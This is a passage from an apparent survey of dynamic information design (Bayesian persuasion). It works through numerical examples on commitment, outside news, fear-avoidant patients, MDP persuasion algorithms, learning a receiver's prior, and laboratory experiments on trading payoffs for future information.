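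The theorem also extends to a receiver who can stop listening, if the sender never saves up evidence to release all at once. An open plan can then replace any filtered one without making either player worse off, and the receiver benefits from any waiting time the open plan saves. So a sender who dislikes delay has no reason to ration its evidence under these conditions. The site and the worker's employer ration evidence because they profit from the receiver's time.

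### Which of the earlier plans survive

In some of the plans in earlier sections, the best policy for the head of the laboratory is a one-shot signal. She then discloses everything she ever will at the start, and Liu notes that full commitment is stronger than necessary. When she does need full commitment, her reputation or a contract reviewed by an outside evaluator might provide it.

A sender who cannot commit can also keep to a plan of releasing rare but decisive news at a steady rate. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) studies a platform whose user can process only a limited amount of information at a time. Under the platform's best plan, the user remains as uncertain as at the start until the decisive signal arrives. Until then, both face the same problem as on the first day, so the platform has no reason to deviate and earns as much as it would with full commitment.

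The consultant's firm makes a repeated choice, so Koh and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. In that example, though, the earlier numbers show that the consultant only needs to commit to the next signal, as long as the commitment comes before the firm decides whether to run the pilot. After the first period of the pilot, the next signal alone is worth the promised 5/6 to the firm. Each reward therefore fulfills the whole promise, and from the new belief the consultant would choose the rest of the plan anyway. The threat of silence still works because, although the consultant would want to make a new offer if the firm disobeyed, the consultant's best new offer would leave the firm no better off than silence. Promising full disclosure after two periods would fail, because after the first period the consultant would want to start the two periods again.

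Early disclosure stops working when the sender doesn't yet have the information it would need to disclose. Koh and colleagues find that their theorem fails if the sender learns about the state only gradually, or if something public keeps changing, and they put two earlier models in this category. One is a version of Ely's email problem with a forward-looking worker, where the sender can't announce a message before it arrives. The other is the product launch, where nobody knows how fast the market will grow. In that model, the manager does disclose information early, by pipetting, but he earns less than he could with commitment.

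## When the receiver has other information or avoids it

Most of the plans so far rely on the sender's threat to withhold information. This threat is weaker if the receiver can learn about the state from someone else or by trying things out. Senkov, for example, points out that an investor could hire an expert to inspect the startup's laboratory, but assumes in the main model that such experts are too expensive. The threat may not work at all on a receiver who would rather not know the state.

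### Outside news before a deadline

In *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information*, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier (2020) study a receiver who must accept or reject an offer by a deadline. Between periods, both players see a signal that the sender can't control. In one example, a law firm must promote a lawyer within a fixed number of years or dismiss her. She can test her ability by choosing how ambitiously to argue her cases, but she also builds a court record that she can't control. She can commit only to the current test, and both sides discount the future.

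Suppose a good lawyer is worth 2 to the firm, a bad lawyer is worth 0, and dismissing a lawyer is worth 1. There are two years, and the discount factor is 0.9. The firm initially thinks the lawyer is good with probability 0.3, and in the final year it promotes her if it thinks that probability is at least 0.5. Between the two years, a bad lawyer has a 50% chance of a courtroom disaster. A good lawyer never has one, so a disaster proves that the lawyer is bad.

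In the first year the firm is harder to persuade, because a year's wait might expose a bad lawyer. At belief $q$ it promotes her immediately only if

$$2q\;\ge\;0.9\,\big[\,2q+\tfrac12(1-q)\,\big],$$

which means a belief of at least 0.69. The threshold then falls to 0.5 in the second year. This creates the deadline effect: the lawyer may gain by keeping the firm uncertain until it is easier to persuade. The firm is willing to wait at beliefs from 0.41 upward.

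| Lawyer's plan | Chance of promotion | Chance that she is bad and promoted | Lawyer's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for 0.69 in the first year | 43% | 13% | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| Aim for 0.41, then wait | 52% | 22% | 0.47 | 1.00 |

Waiting gets more bad lawyers promoted, and the firm ends up no better off than if it had dismissed her at the start.

Waiting can also hurt her through the overshooting effect. Good outside news can push the firm's belief past the first-year threshold, which leaves the firm surer than it needed to be and leads it to make fewer mistakes in her favour. One year without a disaster raises its belief from 0.41 to 0.58, still below the threshold of 0.69. With three years until the deadline, the firm would start waiting at a belief of 0.36, and two years without a disaster would raise that to 0.69, the level she wants to avoid, so she does better persuading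 the firm in the first year. The later deadline therefore leads to an earlier decision and raises the firm's payoff from 1.00 to 1.17.

If outside news can only prove that a good lawyer is good, it raises the belief to 1. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the sender then always persuades early. Suppose half of good lawyers prove themselves between the two years. The first-year threshold is 0.58, and the lawyer can get promoted immediately with probability 0.52. Waiting would lower her chance to 0.45, even before discounting.

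When outside news can only expose bad lawyers, the sender waits only if both players are patient, the deadline is close and the news is moderately accurate. In the two-year example, she waits only if the news exposes between about 39% and 92% of bad lawyers. Less accurate news barely raises the first-year threshold, while more accurate news pushes the firm's belief past it. Without a deadline, or without outside news, she always persuades the firm in the first year.

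More accurate outside news can even help the sender. Bizzotto and Vigier (2020), in *Can a Better Informed Listener be Easier to Persuade?*, study a model with three meetings and news that is sometimes wrong. In the judge and prosecutor example with a discount factor of 0.89, the lowest belief at which the judge convicts at the first meeting falls from 0.70 to 0.66 when the news between meetings is right 71% of the time instead of 70%.

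The threshold drops because more accurate news changes the prosecutor's plan for the second meeting. With less accurate news, he would try to win a conviction then, which would require telling her something useful, so she is tempted to wait for it. With more accurate news, he would rather wait until the third meeting, and nothing he plans to disclose is worth waiting for. He would like to promise at the outset to disclose less later, but he can't commit to that, and the more accurate news makes the promise unnecessary. The effect requires at least three meetings and news that is never conclusive.

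### A receiver who learns by acting

Some receivers produce their own information. In *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (D'Antoni, Lehrer and colleagues, 2024), a tax office wants to deter a taxpayer from evading tax, but the taxpayer can learn how strict enforcement is by evading and seeing what happens.

Suppose enforcement is equally likely to be weak or strong. Evading for a year is worth 1 on average under weak enforcement and −1 under strong enforcement. An evader escapes detection 80% of the time if enforcement is weak and 20% if it is strong. There are two years and no discounting. Without information from the office, he evades in the first year, and evades again in the second if he escaped detection. His expected gain is 0.3.

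| Tax office's plan | Average number of years of evasion |
|---|---|
| Say nothing | 1.5 |
| One message at the start | 0.33 |
| A message in the second year, only if he paid in the first | 0.30 |

Under the last plan, when enforcement is weak, the office admits it 60% of the time. He evades only when he hears this admission, so his expected gain is again 0.3 and he is just willing to pay in the first year.

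The promise has to depend on what he does, because if the office sent the second-year message regardless, he could evade first and then combine the message with what he had learned. D'Antoni and colleagues prove that an office that can't make its message conditional should disclose everything at the start. An office that sees only a noisy sign of his behaviour can still use the conditional plan if the sign is accurate enough.

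### Keeping the receiver indifferent or promising the truth

In other projects the receiver learns from the absence of success. *Disclosure in Multistage Projects* (Ali 2019) studies a project that needs two successes, which are possible only if the project is good. The sender sees both successes, while the receiver sees only the second. They both get the reward at the end, but only the receiver bears the cost of each period of work.

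In Ali's example, the reward is 4, a period of work costs 0.4, the project is good with probability 0.8, and a good project succeeds with probability 0.4 in each period. Working one more period is worthwhile if the chance that the first stage is complete is at least 0.25. Without a final success, that chance eventually falls to 0.19, and the receiver would quit.

The sender can respond with an indifference policy or a promise policy. Under the indifference policy, she encourages him if the first stage is complete. If it isn't, she admits this with probability 30% and otherwise encourages him too. Encouragement raises his belief that the stage is complete to exactly 0.25, and he works for one more period. She repeats this every period, and the probability that she admits the stage is incomplete climbs towards 40%. Under the promise policy, she asks him to work for a fixed number of periods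 and then tells him the truth.

The policies differ only for projects with no success by the time the receiver would have quit. The table shows how many of these projects have a first success before he stops.

| Chance of success per period in a good project | Longest promise he accepts | First success under the promise | First success under indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 period | 1.5% | 1.8% |
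| 0.35 | 3 periods | 5.5% | 4.6% |

When successes are rarer, a run of failures is weaker evidence against the project, so both players have more reason to continue. The results also depend on the restriction to whole periods. In the first row, the receiver narrowly refuses a second period, so the one-period promise leaves him a rent of about 0.28. In the second row, the three-period promise leaves him only 0.03.

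Ali also considers a sender who makes bad news slightly less likely today and more likely tomorrow. Early on, the project may well be good, and an extra period gives her a real chance of seeing a first success to report. That chance is worth more to her than the extra disclosure the receiver demands for waiting. Later, the chance has almost gone, and she loses more from the extra disclosure than she gains from the extra period. This suggests that she should start with promises and switch to indifference, although Ali doesn't solve for the overall best policy.

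Ali contrasts this with Ely's email problem. Ali and Ball both say that the best rule for a myopic worker in that problem is also best for a patient one. Ely's sender already knows the state, while Ali's sender learns something by keeping the project going.

### Stopping neither too early nor too late

All these senders want as much, or as little, of an action as possible. In *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the sender wants the receiver to stop at a particular time. In one application, the sender is a supervisor and the receiver is a doctoral student whose project may be a dead end.

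Suppose the project is feasible with probability ½, and a feasible project produces a breakthrough at a rate of 10% a month. The supervisor and the student both discount at 1% a month, and abandoning the project is worth 1 to each. A breakthrough is worth 2 to the supervisor. It is worth 3 to the student if the topic is valuable and 1.5 if the topic is ordinary, and only the supervisor knows which.

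The longer the receiver works without a breakthrough, the more likely a dead end becomes. He would stop after 13.9 months if he knew the topic was ordinary, and after 29.4 months if he knew it was valuable. The sender would like him to stop after 22 months. He initially believes the topic has only a 0.1 probability of being valuable, so without her help he stops after 17 months.

A signal at the start doesn't help her here. Her best plan over time has two disclosures, at approximately these dates:

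- **Month 20.** If the topic is ordinary, she tells him so with probability 93%, and he quits. If he hears nothing, his belief that it is valuable jumps to 0.62.
- **Month 23.** She tells him to stop if the topic is ordinary, and also in 40% of the cases where it is valuable. Otherwise he knows that it is valuable and works until month 29.4.

The prospect of the first disclosure keeps him working past month 17, and hearing nothing then encourages him to go on. The second disclosure gets him to stop sooner, since at a belief of 0.62 he would otherwise continue until about month 26. The advice to stop must also cover some valuable topics, because she wants those projects to end too. It leaves him with a belief of 0.4, at which he would choose to stop at exactly month 23.

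If his initial belief were above 1/3, he would reach month 22 without her help, and she would need at most the brake. If he were pessimistic enough, she would reveal everything at the first date and would not need the second date.

Whether the accelerator works best at one date depends on how each player feels about uncertainty over the stopping time. Chen and Liu measure this with the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, $-u''(t)/u'(t)$, which divides the curvature of a payoff function by its slope. If the supervisor's coefficient is higher than the student's, she does best to accept an earlier date in exchange for a fixed one. This always holds in their model when the two discount rates are equal. If the student is much more impatient than the supervisor, the comparison reverses over some interval before month 22, and she reveals ordinary topics gradually during that interval, possibly with a single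 disclosure before or after it. If the student is myopic, disclosure is gradual throughout the encouraging phase.

The discount-rate comparisons for the postdoc and the website are special cases of this idea. The players' ranking by the coefficient can also change over time, so one plan can include both kinds of disclosure.

The plan for the pessimistic student requires long-term commitment. Without it, in the equilibrium Chen and Liu describe, she starts revealing ordinary topics at month 17, has revealed half of them by month 19, and keeps him only just willing to work. He stops by month 22 even if the topic is valuable. They argue that the early disclosures in Koh and colleagues' work can't replace commitment here, because those work for a receiver who is only waiting for information. The student also works for the breakthrough, and would carry on if he knew the topic was valuable.

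### A patient who would rather not know

Every promise so far assumes that the receiver wants the information. Chen (2026), in *Information Greenhouse*, studies a patient who avoids a medical test because he dreads the result. The doctor can't alter the result, which shows whether he is sick, but she controls what he learns about his outlook without treatment, both before and after the test. She cares only about his health, but he also cares about the burden of treatment and how hopeful he feels while he waits for the outcome.

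For example, suppose health is worth 1 and the patient is sick with probability 0.8. Without treatment, a sick patient recovers with probability 0.8 if his outlook is good and 0.2 if it is poor, and the two outlooks are equally likely. Treatment raises the probability of recovery to 0.9, but its burden reduces his payoff by 0.65. Before the test, he values a later payoff of $v$ at $1-(1-v)^2$. This function is concave, so he prefers staying uncertain to learning the truth early.

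| His choice | What the doctor then tells him about his outlook | Value to him |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the test | Nothing | 0.84 |
| Refuse the test | Everything | 0.78 |
| Take the test | Nothing | 0.80 |
| Take the test | Everything | 0.76 |

He prefers silence, so the harshest way she can respond if he refuses the test is to tell him the whole truth, which is the reverse of the usual threat. Promising him the truth if he takes the test would also fail, since 0.76 is less than 0.78. If she promises to say nothing after the test, he takes it but then turns down treatment, because he is still too hopeful about doing without it.

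Her best plan is in between. If he takes the test and is sick, she reveals a poor outlook in 71% of the cases where it is poor. Otherwise she reassures him, leaving him 77.5% sure that his outlook is good. This makes the test worth 0.78 to him, just enough for him to take it, and 35% of sick patients accept treatment. Chen calls this policy "committed comfort".

This patient is "fear-avoidant", meaning that he would refuse the test if he were certain of a poor outlook. Chen proves that no policy that discloses information only before the test can get such a patient to take it, because he is too afraid to take it after bad news and has too little reason to after good news.

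If the burden of treatment is below about 0.62, the same patient is "fear-reactive", and a poor outlook makes him want the test. The doctor should then warn him in advance. With a burden of 0.5, she reveals a good outlook in 54% of the cases where it is good and otherwise says nothing. She stays silent 73% of the time, which lowers his belief in a good outlook to 0.32, and he then takes the test and accepts treatment if he is sick. Warning in advance is also the best policy whenever the cost of the test is physical and not psychological, if the doctor can get the patient to take it at all.

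Committed comfort requires long-term commitment. Once the fear-avoidant patient has taken the test, the doctor would rather alarm him, because that would get 55% of sick patients treated instead of 35%. If she can't commit not to do this, he refuses the test. Warning in advance doesn't have this problem, because she has nothing more to disclose after he takes the test.

The pace of bad news can matter too. In *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, Duraj and He (2019) consider a receiver who feels each change in belief as a gain or a loss, where a loss twice as large hurts less than twice as much. Several small pieces of bad news then hurt more than one large one, so the receiver would rather learn everything at once than get bad news gradually. But under common assumptions about these feelings, telling everything at once is still not the best policy.

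Chen's results change again if the patient can refuse to see the doctor. No policy then gets a fear-avoidant patient treated. A fear-reactive patient with a burden of 0.5 comes only if the doctor promises to tell him almost everything before the test, and the share of sick patients treated falls from 73% to 51%. If he starts out 60% sure of a good outlook, even a promise of the full truth would keep him away, so the doctor has to promise some reassurance before the test as well. If he starts out more than about 73% sure, he stays at home whatever she promises.

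## Computing the policy and learning the receiver's prior

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand, and the sender knows the receiver's prior. With more periods and possible events, the sender would need an algorithm to find its best plan. It might also have to infer the prior from the receiver's actions.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*, study the first problem in a Markov decision process, where a decision-maker moves between a finite number of positions, and the current position and action determine the payoff and the chance of each next position. (Positions are usually called "states", but here "state" means what the receiver doesn't know.) Both players see the position. In each period the sender also sees a state hidden from the receiver, drawn afresh with probabilities that depend on the position, and recommends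 an action. The game has a fixed last period and no discounting, and the sender stops making recommendations if the receiver ever disobeys.

### Why the sender needs a memory

If the receiver is myopic, the sender can base its recommendation on the current position and hidden state alone. Doing so with a patient receiver can greatly reduce the sender's utility. Bernasconi and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing platform (the sender) that wants drivers at the airport.

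Suppose a driver is equally likely to start with a passenger bound for the airport or with an empty car. If the car is empty, he can stay in town and earn 2, or drive to the airport unpaid, which is worth 2 to the platform. At the airport, a fare is waiting at one of two terminals, and only the platform knows which. The driver earns 2 if he picks the right terminal, or he can instead take a shuttle run that pays him 1 and is worth 1 to the platform. A driver with an empty car therefore goes to the airport only if he is sure the platform will tell him which terminal has the fare.

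| Platform's policy at the airport | Its payoff if he came with a passenger | Its payoff if his car was empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never name the terminal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always name the terminal | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Name it only if he came empty | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The third policy requires the platform to remember how the driver got there. In the paper's example, the platform earns at most 25 without memory and at most 30 with it.

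Finding the best policy without memory is also NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it in time growing only polynomially with the size of the problem would yield similarly fast algorithms for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which on a road map means finding the smallest set of towns that touches every road.

In the persuasion version, half of all receivers start by choosing between a sure payoff of 1 and a trip that the sender wants them to take. The trip puts them on a random road, and they then go to the town at one end. A town is worth 1 to a receiver if the sender reveals its hidden state (an informative town) and ½ if the sender says nothing (a silent town), so these receivers accept the trip only if every road leads to at least one informative town. The other half arrive in a random town without giving up a sure payoff.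 The sender earns ½ from each of them in a silent town and nothing in an informative one, so it wants as few informative towns as possible.

With four towns and a road between every pair, three towns must be informative, and the sender's expected payoff is 9/16. A sender with memory can earn 3/4, with no puzzle to solve, by informing the receivers who took the trip and saying nothing to the others. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that without memory it is hard even to get within a certain fixed percentage of the best payoff.

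### Recording history as a promise

A policy with memory is hard to compute because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of periods. With five positions, three actions and ten periods, there are about 190 billion by the last period.

The way out is the promised payoff, which Zhao and colleagues also use to summarise the past. Their sender has to keep track of the receiver's belief as well. Here the position alone tells the receiver how likely each hidden state is, so the position and the promise are enough. (For the same reason, the algorithm doesn't apply to the consultant, whose secret never changes.)

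Suppose the sender owes the receiver $w$ at position $s$. It recommends an action $a$ that depends on the hidden state $\theta$, and if the next position is $s'$ it will then owe $w'(a,s')$. The policy is honest if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,a,\theta)+w'(a,s')\,\big]\;\ge\; w,$$

where $r$ is the receiver's payoff today. In words, today's payoff and the new promise together must cover the old promise. For example, take a driver who is owed 3, expects to earn 1 today and is equally likely to end up at the airport or in town. The two new promises must average at least 2. They could be 3 at the airport and 1 in town, if the platform finds large promises cheaper to keep at the airport.

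The policy must also satisfy a compliance condition like the one in Zhao and colleagues' model. If both conditions hold at every step, working backwards from the last period shows that the sender keeps every promise and the receiver always complies. The sender can therefore check the conditions one step at a time, without listing the histories. In the airport example, the platform owes 2 to a driver who came empty and 1 to a driver who brought a passenger, and needs no other record of the trip.

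A promise could still be any number, so the algorithm rounds promises to a grid. Working backward from the last period, it fills in a table of the sender's best payoff for each position and promise, using the table for the following period. With $H$ periods and payoffs between 0 and 1 in each, a grid spacing of $\varepsilon/2H$ limits the receiver's gain from disobeying to $\varepsilon$. For ten periods, five positions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the table has about 100,000 entries. The computing time grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the problem.

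The sender earns at least as much as under the best exact policy, provided that the receiver obeys. The receiver may not obey, because rounding can leave a promise slightly too small. For example, an empty driver who responds to even tiny differences in earnings stays in town if the platform's promise falls slightly short of 2.

### Finding out what the receiver believes

All of this assumes that the sender knows the receiver's prior. *Learning to Design Information* drops this assumption. The sender knows how often each state occurs, but the receiver has its own fixed belief, which may be wrong. A new state occurs each period, as in the paper's examples with a known prior.

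One application involves a company that charges customers for each request they send to a language model. The company can tell whether a request is likely to succeed, and it wants the customer to go ahead either way. Suppose going ahead is worth 1 to the customer if the request will succeed and −1 if it will fail, and stopping is worth 0. One request in eight succeeds. The customer is more optimistic and puts the odds of success at $\rho$ to 1, but the company doesn't know $\rho$.

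The company recommends every request that will succeed, and recommends one that will fail with probability $q$. After a recommendation, the customer's odds rise to $\rho/q$, so a myopic customer goes ahead if $\rho\ge q$. If the company knew $\rho$, it would set $q=\rho$.

Each response to a recommendation therefore shows whether $\rho$ is above or below $q$, so the company can find $\rho$ by binary search. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.6. The customer goes ahead at $q=0.5$ but not at 0.75 or 0.625, so $\rho$ is between 0.5 and 0.625. Each answer halves the range, so after ten answers it is less than 0.001 wide. With more than two states, the algorithm finds the odds for one pair at a time.

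### Making it unprofitable to lie

A patient customer may pretend to be a pessimist. If he refuses at $q=0.5$, the company will conclude that he is one and send him more accurate recommendations from then on. By refusing, he gives up only about 0.09, his expected gain from going ahead at that point.

The algorithm makes him wait for the benefit. After recording his answer, it keeps the same signal for another $m$ periods and ignores what he does in them. If it also counted his later answers, the ones near the end of the wait would affect the signal almost at once. Since he can gain at most 1 a period from a better signal, lying is worth no more than

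$$\frac{\gamma^{\,m+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is his discount factor. The wait that brings this below the 0.09 he would lose depends heavily on his patience:

| Customer's discount factor | Periods of waiting that rule out the lie |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | about 700 |
| 0.999 | about 9,300 |

As $q$ gets close to 0.6, he loses almost nothing by refusing, so he may still lie. But such a lie can only mislead the company about whether his odds are above or below a nearby number, so the error is small.

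Even a small error in the estimated prior could greatly reduce the sender's payoff later. If the company set $q$ to 0.601, the customer would never go ahead, and the company's payoff would drop from 0.65 a period to zero. The last part of the algorithm therefore adds a safety margin. For example, the company could set $q$ to 0.599, which would lower its payoff by less than 0.001 a period. In general, the sender makes every recommendation slightly more convincing than it needs to be under the estimated prior, and sometimes reveals the state so that beliefs still average to the prior.

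### How much the sender loses by learning

The standard measure is regret, the difference between what the sender would have earned over $T$ periods if it had known the prior and what it does earn. Against the one-shot signal repeated $T$ times, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\log^2 T}{1-\gamma}.$$

One factor of $\log T$ comes from the number of questions, since the estimate must be accurate to within about $1/T$. The other comes from the wait after each question, which also accounts for the dependence on $1-\gamma$. The safety margin adds only a constant. The average loss per period therefore falls to zero as $T$ grows.

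It may take a very long time to become small, though. With a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 82,000 on the company's loss over a million periods, when the company could have earned 650,000. Over 10,000 periods, the limit is larger than everything the company could have earned. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual loss may be much lower.

The paper proves a bound of the same order against the dynamic benchmark, which is the most a sender who knows the prior could earn by offering information later in exchange for compliance now. The first safety margin can fail here because, while it makes today's recommendation more convincing, it can also lower what the receiver expects to gain from later ones, and that expectation is part of why he obeys today. The second algorithm therefore mixes in some full disclosure, which raises the receiver's payoff.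 This margin reduces the sender's payoff more, so the estimate has to be accurate to about $1/T^2$. Squaring $T$ only doubles its logarithm, so the order of the bound stays the same.

### A receiver who never discounts

When $\gamma=1$, no wait is long enough, and the paper proves that every learning algorithm has some prior for which its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The proof treats the customer as a buyer in an auction. His odds $\rho$ are his value for the item, his chance of going ahead with a good request is his chance of getting the item, and his chance of going ahead with a bad request is the price.

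Any learning algorithm then amounts to a menu. Each value of $\rho$ gives one item, which is how often a customer with that value goes ahead in each state when he plays his best response to the algorithm. A customer can choose any item on the menu by behaving throughout as if he had the corresponding value. For the same reason, a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value can't charge every buyer exactly that value.

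Suppose $\rho$ could be 3/8 or 1. If the company always sets $q=3/8$, it loses 0.55 per period with the optimist ($\rho=1$), who would have accepted $q=1$. If it always sets $q=1$, the pessimist ($\rho=3/8$) never goes ahead, and the company loses 0.45 per period. More elaborate menus do better in the worst case, but the paper proves that they still lose at least 1/16 per period for some odds between 3/8 and 1.

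If the customer discounts, the same argument shows that any algorithm's regret is at least of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ when $T$ is large. This bound grows with the customer's patience, so patience hurts a sender who has to learn the prior, even though it helps one who already knows it.

The sender's patience also matters because, according to the paper, an impatient sender might stop caring about the future before it had finished learning. The method also needs a new state each period. With a fixed state, every test would reveal some of the information the sender has to offer.

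### Evidence from the laboratory

The theory assumes that receivers work out what a promise is worth and trust the sender to keep it. The closest experimental test is *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020). In it, the receiver could give up some payoff now in return for honest messages later, but the sender couldn't commit to anything.

In each round, an investment was equally likely to be good or bad. The sender saw which it was and sent the message "invest" or "don't invest", and the receiver then chose full, partial or no investment. The sender's payoffs from these choices were 1, 1/3 and 0, regardless of the state. The receiver got 1 for full investment in the good state or no investment in the bad state, 2/3 for partial investment in either state, and 0 for full investment in the bad state. The discount factor was 3/4, and the receiver learned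 the state after each round.

Without useful messages, the receiver does best by always investing partially. Both players can do better if the sender is honest and the receiver still invests partially when told not to invest. Investing partially in a bad round costs the receiver 1/3, but the sender would lie if the receiver didn't do it. A sender who lies in a bad round earns 1 now and 1/3 in every later round, a discounted total of 2. An honest sender earns 2⅓ if the receiver still invests partially when told not to invest, but only 1½ if the receiver invests nothing after such a message.

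Wilson and Vespa's *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (2019) gives these results for the last eight games of each version:

| Version | Sender honest in the bad state | Full investment in the good state | Partial investment after "don't invest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout the game | 26% | 28% | 39% |
| Receiver also sees what the sender would have said in the other state | 32% | 35% | 38% |
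| Players can transfer money | 57% | 52% | 12% |
| Players can chat first | 80% | 86% | 73% |

Senders with a fixed partner were not significantly more honest than senders who got a new partner every round. Most pairs who could chat found the bargain, and about three quarters of the chats mentioned it. Only 7% of those mentioned a punishment for breaking it. Wilson and Vespa attribute the failures without chat to players not coordinating on how to divide the gains.

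So people can trade a payoff now for information later, at least if they can discuss the deal. The experiment can't show whether a sender who could commit would find the best plan, or whether gradual disclosure would beat a single late report. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) varies the sender's ability to commit, and subjects respond broadly as the theory predicts. But the game is one-shot, so the sender has no later information to promise. Dong and Huang (2026) registered a two-stage experiment with 360 participants, *An Experimental Study of Dynamic Disclosure Games*, but the receiver only guesses the state and has nothing to gain by waiting.

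Another experiment tests how promised information affects behaviour when there is no strategic sender. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Free Information Acquisition*, argue that the prospect of free information can make people want to buy more information. In their experiment, participants could pay for extra information before, during or after four free draws of red or blue balls. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, participants who expected further free draws were willing to pay more if they had seen two balls of the same colour, and less if they had seen one of each. A sender who promises future information may therefore lead a receiver who already leans towards one conclusion to look for other sources now.
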